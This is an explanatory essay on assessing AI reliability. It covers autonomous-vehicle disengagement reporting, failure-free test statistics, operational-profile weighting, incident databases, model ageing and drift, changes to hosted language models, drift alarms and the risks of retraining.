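Hong, Min and colleagues used disengagements partly because it can be hard to decide who is responsible for a collision. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also treats the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. But the count depends on the test driver as well as the car. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. Pan and colleagues point out that if a car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, no disengagement is recorded.

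Comparisons between companies are also unfair when their cars drive in different places. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where difficult situations may be far more frequent per mile than on quiet suburban roads. The records don't include the type of road or the speed, so an analyst can't correct for this difference.

California has changed what autonomous vehicle companies must report. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations that followed a detected failure or were needed for safe operation. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, companies also reported many routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). Under these rules, a takeover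 counts only if the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

The new measures should track danger more closely, but they end a long series of comparable records. The disengagement reports for the year to November 2025 still covered more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV (2026). The word "malfunction" could also leave some failures unreported. If a network fails to recognise a cyclist but is working exactly as built, a company might not report the takeover that follows.

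### How many tests without a failure?

Before release, a developer may have no failures to count. Testing can still set an upper limit on the failure probability. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some value, the developer needs enough successes that a system with that value would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

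(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials. To make the same claim, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total if one fails and about 63,000 if two fail.

The trials must also be independent and representative of actual use. A camera can record 30,000 video frames in under 17 minutes, but these amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The count applies to one version of the system, so if the developer changes the model after a failure, the earlier successes no longer count in full.

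California's new rules require light autonomous vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing and heavy ones 500,000 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a light vehicle had no failures in 50,000 miles, its developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once every 17,000 miles. To claim a rate below one failure per 100 million miles with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 million miles without a failure.

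### Adding evidence from design

A developer can sometimes run fewer trials if it also uses what engineers knew before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests with evidence from design and verification, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. This method includes only the beliefs that engineers can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

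Suppose that engineers are 90% sure from their design work that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and they want to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. The other 10% of their belief could lie anywhere above 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, all of it lies just above 1 in 10,000, where the system would miss the target but be least likely to fail during the trials. Even then, about 8,300 trials without a failure are enough, instead of 30,000.

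The saving depends on the engineers being 90% sure. If they were only 50% sure, the same calculation would require about 32,700 trials, more than the test that uses no earlier evidence. Anyone who relies on this method therefore has to justify the 90%, which may be as hard as running more tests.

### Weighting tests by how people use the system

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculate a classifier's failure probability from its operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. From a sample of operational data, they estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. They then test the classifier on random inputs from each cell, multiply each cell's error rate by the cell's frequency, and add up the results.

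In one example, a network classified points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it during use raised the rate to 0.49%. The weighted rate was higher because most errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were most common.

The network's error rate on ordinary test data was much higher, at 1.80%. This is odd because the method assumes that the data represent actual use, and if they do, the ordinary test already gives an unbiased estimate. One possible cause is that Zhao, Huang and colleagues take the network's most common answer as correct in cells with no labelled data. A cell that the network always gets wrong then counts as free of errors.

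The published upper limit of 0.490% also looks too low. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published limit matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. Using the variance's square root, as the formula requires, gives a limit of about 0.9%. The published limit is right only if the variance column contains standard deviations.

Photographs have far more dimensions than points on a square, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the researchers first compressed the images and then tested only the 23,000 most frequent cells. This takes about 43 hours at 6.74 seconds per cell. The estimated failure probability was 23.4%, higher than the ordinary test error of 8.5% because the method also counts errors on slightly altered copies of the images.

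Some of those altered copies may rarely occur in practice. In a related paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same group warns that testers who ignore the operational profile may spend their budget on unrealistic inputs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They derive the classifier's maximum acceptable error rate from a safety target for the whole vehicle.

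The weights are valid only while people use the system in the same way. For example, the traffic-sign detector that misses signs in fog would need new weights if it were used on a foggier coast.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from live data and watching for sudden changes. This takes fairly little work because the live inputs need no labels, and the operator can keep the error rates already measured for each cell. However, new weights can't account for a kind of input that nobody tested, such as a newly designed sign. Drift can cause failures by introducing such inputs.

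### A banking example

Reliability targets often state a chance of success over a period, which an engineer can convert into an MTBF. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, the outline for the planned specification TS 25570, describes a rule engine in a banking product. The target was an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure. At a constant failure rate,

exp(−24/MTBF) = 0.85, so MTBF = 24 / −ln(0.85) ≈ 148 hours.

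This is a modest target, because an engine that only just met it would have less than a 1% chance of going 30 days without a failure.

According to the outline, modelling revealed 45 more potential failures, and the engine has had no reported failures since developers fixed them. The outline doesn't give the running time, so this record is hard to judge. The rule for failure-free tests also works for hours. Supporting an MTBF of 148 hours with 95% confidence takes 3 × 148, or about 440 hours (18 days) of continuous running without a failure.

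The engine's starting reliability is hard to believe. The outline gives it a probability of 10⁻⁸ of running for one hour without failure, which implies a failure about every three minutes, even though the engine had passed extensive testing. If 10⁻⁸ was meant as the probability of failure, the engine was already far better than the target. The example is also an easy case for a reliability-growth model, because the engine follows written rules and contains no trained network.

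### Why incident lists can't give a rate

Public lists of AI incidents record failures but not exposure. The AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, had 126 incidents when Hong, Lian and colleagues examined it in 2021. They classed 72 as reliability problems, and 29 of those (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Journalists are far more likely to report a fatal crash than a wrong translation, so the 40% can't be taken as the share of all AI failures that hurt someone.

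The database had grown to 878 incidents by December 2024, according to Zheng and colleagues. It may have grown because AI systems became less reliable, more people used them, or journalists paid more attention. Zheng and colleagues explain that the database can't provide a probability of failure because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many incidents go unreported.

Ten listed incidents for one product can fit different failure rates, depending on how often people used it and what share of its failures reached the list. If people used it a million times and half of the failures were listed, it failed 20 times per million uses. If they used it a billion times and only 1% of the failures were listed, it failed once per million uses.

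Engineers can still use incident lists to learn how systems fail and decide what to test. To estimate failure rates for AI agents, Pan and colleagues want operators to log each failure with the hours worked or tool calls made, the software version and any repair. DR-AIR contains no such records for agents yet.

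## Does a deployed model get worse with age?

A model's weights are numbers in a file, and they don't wear out. An undamaged copy on unchanged hardware and software does the same calculations after three years as on its first day. But many models become less accurate after release, because accuracy also depends on the data they receive, what counts as a right answer, and the software around them.

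### Four causes of ageing

In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, Pr(x) is how often input x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong. Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will need to return within a month. Four kinds of change could raise the model's probability of failure.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the formula | Internal fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
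| The inputs | The hospital admits more elderly patients | Pr(x) changes | No |
| The right answers | A new treatment keeps similar patients out of hospital | w(x) changes, although the model's outputs don't | No |
| The surrounding software | A new records system drops some blood tests | The model receives a different x for the same patient | Yes |
| The model itself | The supplier switches to a cheaper version | w(x) changes because the outputs do | Depends on what the supplier promised |

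Researchers call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the right answers concept drift. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) add label shift, a change in how common each answer is, and note that these forms of drift often occur together.

An influx of elderly patients or a new treatment is not a fault, because nothing inside the system is defective. Pan and colleagues nevertheless classify drift as a failure of a technical component, alongside software and infrastructure failures. This grouping helps engineers who have to detect the problem, but it doesn't settle who has to fix it. If accuracy falls from 85% to 75% after more elderly patients arrive, the hospital can show that the model no longer does its job, even though the supplier can show that it still works as delivered. A contract that promises a product free from defects favours the supplier, while one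 that promises 80% accuracy on the hospital's current patients, checked every quarter, favours the hospital. Standards also need to state whether such a drop counts against reliability, because it does under ISO/IEC 25059 but may not under ISO/IEC TS 5723.

An AI agent can also become less reliable over time while its weights stay frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) attributes this to the agent's stored memory, which drifts between sessions as the agent compresses and revises its notes. For example, an agent that keeps shortening a customer's file may eventually drop a food allergy. The user may not notice, because the agent's replies can remain well formed. Such a memory loss is an internal fault, since the memory is part of the system.

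### How researchers measure ageing

The best-known experiment is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. It imitates many deployments of the same kind of model:

1. Pick a random deployment date and train a model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure the model's error on test data from that time.
3. Pick a random age, such as 200 days, and measure the error on data from that much later.
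4. Divide the later error by the original one.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and plot the ratio against the model's age.

With only one training date, a single unusual month could look like ageing. Random dates average such months out.

The experiment used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. On each dataset, the researchers tested a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network. All the models predicted well when new, but in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, the model got worse with age. Some models declined gradually, while others were accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the median error stayed low but the worst errors grew. The error sometimes rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could look worse at six months than at twelve.

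Performance held steady in the remaining combinations. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but can't fully explain. But if inputs and right answers kept exactly the same frequencies, a fixed model's expected error would be the same at any age, so something in the data must have changed. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the same change can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. For instance, a random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it has seen, while a linear model can.

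The 91% is the share of combinations that got worse, and it doesn't measure how much worse they got. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the models get worse faster.

Their ratio has another weakness. It compares one model on two sets of data, and the later set may be harder for any model. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, instead compare an old model with a newly trained one on the same year's patients. They use the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the share of its advantage over guessing that a model has lost is

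(AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5).

If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the old one has lost 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

Xiong and colleagues applied this to models that predict suicide attempts from the records of Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. The period included a change of diagnostic codes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Models trained on all the records available at the time lost 5.1% of their advantage after two years and 12.1% after eight. Those trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight.

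### Do more accurate models age faster?

Holzinger and Colletti trained models on all data up to a given year and tested them on every later period. In one task, the models classified students as male or female in 37,921 US school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate models, which detect small local details, were right about 93% of the time on portraits from the period they were trained on. On later portraits, their accuracy fell by nearly 14 percentage points as hairstyles, clothes and image quality changed. The accuracy of the most stable model, a small network that ignores the layout of the image, fell by 7 points.

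Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust in use. But the more accurate models still averaged 79% on later portraits, compared with about 62% for the model whose accuracy changed least. The more accurate models would have been the better choice unless the operator planned to keep them for decades, because the differences disappeared on portraits from the most distant years.

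When sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points over time. The loss may have been small partly because all the models used pretrained language encoders. A classifier "trained up to 2005" could therefore use an encoder that had already learned the vocabulary of later years. An encoder's steadiness also varied by task. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest on product reviews but one of the two least steady on scientific papers.

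### Language models and recent facts

Retraining a large language model at many different dates would cost too much, so researchers usually test one fixed model on facts from successive months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that first became public that month. Models answer without documents or search tools. The researchers fit a curve that starts high, falls and levels off to each model's monthly scores, and treat the month where it levels off as the end of the model's knowledge. This date varied between models. On some tasks, such as ranking US shares, models also did worse for periods after that date.

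Such a fall can mean that the earlier score was too high. A model that "predicts" last year's share prices may have memorized them during training, and it loses this advantage on prices from after its training. The later score is then the better estimate of how the model will perform in use.

A model's knowledge doesn't always stop at a clear date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models knew newer medical guidelines less well than older ones, with a roughly linear decline and no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that more text exists about older guidelines. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises a study of eight models that often gave outdated medical verdicts because older literature dominated their training data. A model can therefore be out of date on the day of its release. The age of its knowledge is also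 uncertain, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that developers' stated cutoffs can differ from measured ones by months or years.

Whether a decline appears can depend on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a decline appeared on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A steady score may therefore mean only that the test doesn't require recent knowledge.

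For an operator, the effect depends on how often users ask about recent events. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about older facts correctly and 30% of those about newer ones. If 5% of questions concern newer facts, overall accuracy is 87%. If that share grows to 40% as the model ages, accuracy falls to 66%. A product that can search for current documents may do much better.

### Clinical systems in daily use

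Most ageing studies replay old data, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that one healthcare organisation was using on real patients. Nobody retrained the models or changed their decision thresholds. None of the four performed as stably as its validation had suggested.

Calibration often deteriorated before the models' ability to rank patients did. Suppose better care halves every patient's risk. A model trained before the change still ranks patients correctly, so its AUC stays the same. But a ward that treats anyone with a predicted risk above 15% will now treat people whose true risk is only 8%, and a hospital that tracks only the AUC would not detect the problem.

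The decline was more strongly associated with changes in the hospital's routines, such as missing or delayed inputs, than with changes in the patients. Four systems in one organisation are too few to show how common this is, and the association doesn't prove that the routines caused the decline. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, much of the apparent ageing of models is a problem with their input data, which retraining may not fix.

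### Changes behind a stable product name

Users of a hosted model can't see whether the provider has replaced it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

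The first version of the study drew heavy criticism because it had used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the critics concluded that neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test, which produced the figures above. The two results are compatible because the critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of composite numbers in the tested range have such a factor, and the March version could recognise many of them as composite.

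The critics also objected that the programming test measured formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which made the code fail in an automatic checker. When Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% of the March version's. Which version is more reliable depends on the definition of failure. A person copying the code would prefer the June version, but a company whose software ran each reply directly would have seen most of its requests to that version fail.

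The critics distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and found no evidence that capability had declined. Much of the fall on prime numbers came from a change in behaviour. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The critics acknowledge that a change in behaviour can affect users as badly as a loss of capability.

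Later studies monitored hosted models continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule for failure-free tests, this shows only that their rate was probably below 0.43 a year, assuming that the endpoints change independently.

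Many endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so that even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

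These methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the answers have become worse. The cause may also be new hardware or software. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can still look healthy on measures such as uptime while such changes happen. A customer who detects a change still has to test the quality of the answers.

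### Regular tests and drift alarms

Regular testing on a fixed set of cases can reveal a changed model or a serving bug like those that affected Claude in 2025. It can't reveal changed inputs, because the test inputs stay the same, so an operator should also test recent cases. If scores fall on both sets, the system itself has probably changed. If they fall only on recent cases, the inputs or the right answers have probably changed. The fixed set also needs updating, since a model that follows a new medical guideline would fail a test based on the old one.

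An alarm on the error rate has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting drift. Suppose an operator checks 100 random outputs a week, and drift suddenly doubles the error rate from its usual 5% to 10%.

| Errors in a week that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 16 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 11 or more | 87 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
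| 13 or more | 13 years | 5 weeks |

The best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a week of extra errors. Checking more outputs would improve both columns, but someone has to label them. Chauvin and colleagues chose a cautious threshold for their hourly monitoring. They reported a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed smaller changes.

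Some alarms combine evidence from several weeks. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists earlier work on medical AI that uses cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts. In the example above, the operator could subtract 7 from each week's errors and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. Weeks with 9, 10 and 10 errors would bring the total to 8, which could trigger an alarm even though no week reached 11 errors.

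All of these alarms can work only once someone knows which outputs were wrong, and that can take a long time. The suicide-risk models predict attempts within a year, so nobody can fully score a prediction until the year is over. With the threshold at 11 errors, this wait would increase the alarm's delay from 2.4 weeks to about 54. If the system made 1,000 predictions a week, drift would cause about 2,700 extra errors before the alarm instead of 120.

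Signals that don't require labels are available sooner. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data gave early warning. But inputs can also change harmlessly, as they did for the models whose performance stayed steady in the experiment by Vela and colleagues. And if the correct answers change but the inputs don't, monitoring the inputs won't detect the change.

### Retraining can introduce new failures

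Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair. In the usual reliability-growth models, repairs lower the failure rate, but a retrained AI model can fail where the old one succeeded. Updates to hosted models carry the same risk. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score on US medical licensing questions fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of its answers may have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. So an operator should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine each new mistake, as well as comparing average scores.

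Retraining can also hide the real fault. If a pipeline starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a model retrained on them will work again, but it will break when someone repairs the pipeline. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining and planning how to return to the previous version.

Training only on the newest data can make a model perform worse. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, models trained only on the current year's records had an average AUC of 0.763 on patients from that year, compared with 0.800 for models that also used earlier records. The wait for outcomes also limits retraining. A model that predicts outcomes over a year can learn fully only from patients seen at least a year ago, so its newest complete data are already at least a year old when it goes into use.

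Vela and colleagues warn that automatic retraining can make a model forget what it learned earlier or settle on a poor solution, and report that high-risk industries such as healthcare have mostly avoided it. Xiong and colleagues propose building models that need retraining less often. Their method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. It then considers mixtures of these models, discards those that do badly on current patients, and chooses the model whose worst performance across the remaining mixtures is best. ADAPT lost 2.6% of its advantage over guessing after two years and 7.7% after eight. Models trained on all available records lost about twice as much after two years and one and a half times as much after eight. A competing method that guards against a wider range of futures lost only 5.2% after eight years, but its predictions were much less accurate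 from the start. ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of past years, so an event with no precedent in the records, such as a new pandemic, could still make it fail.
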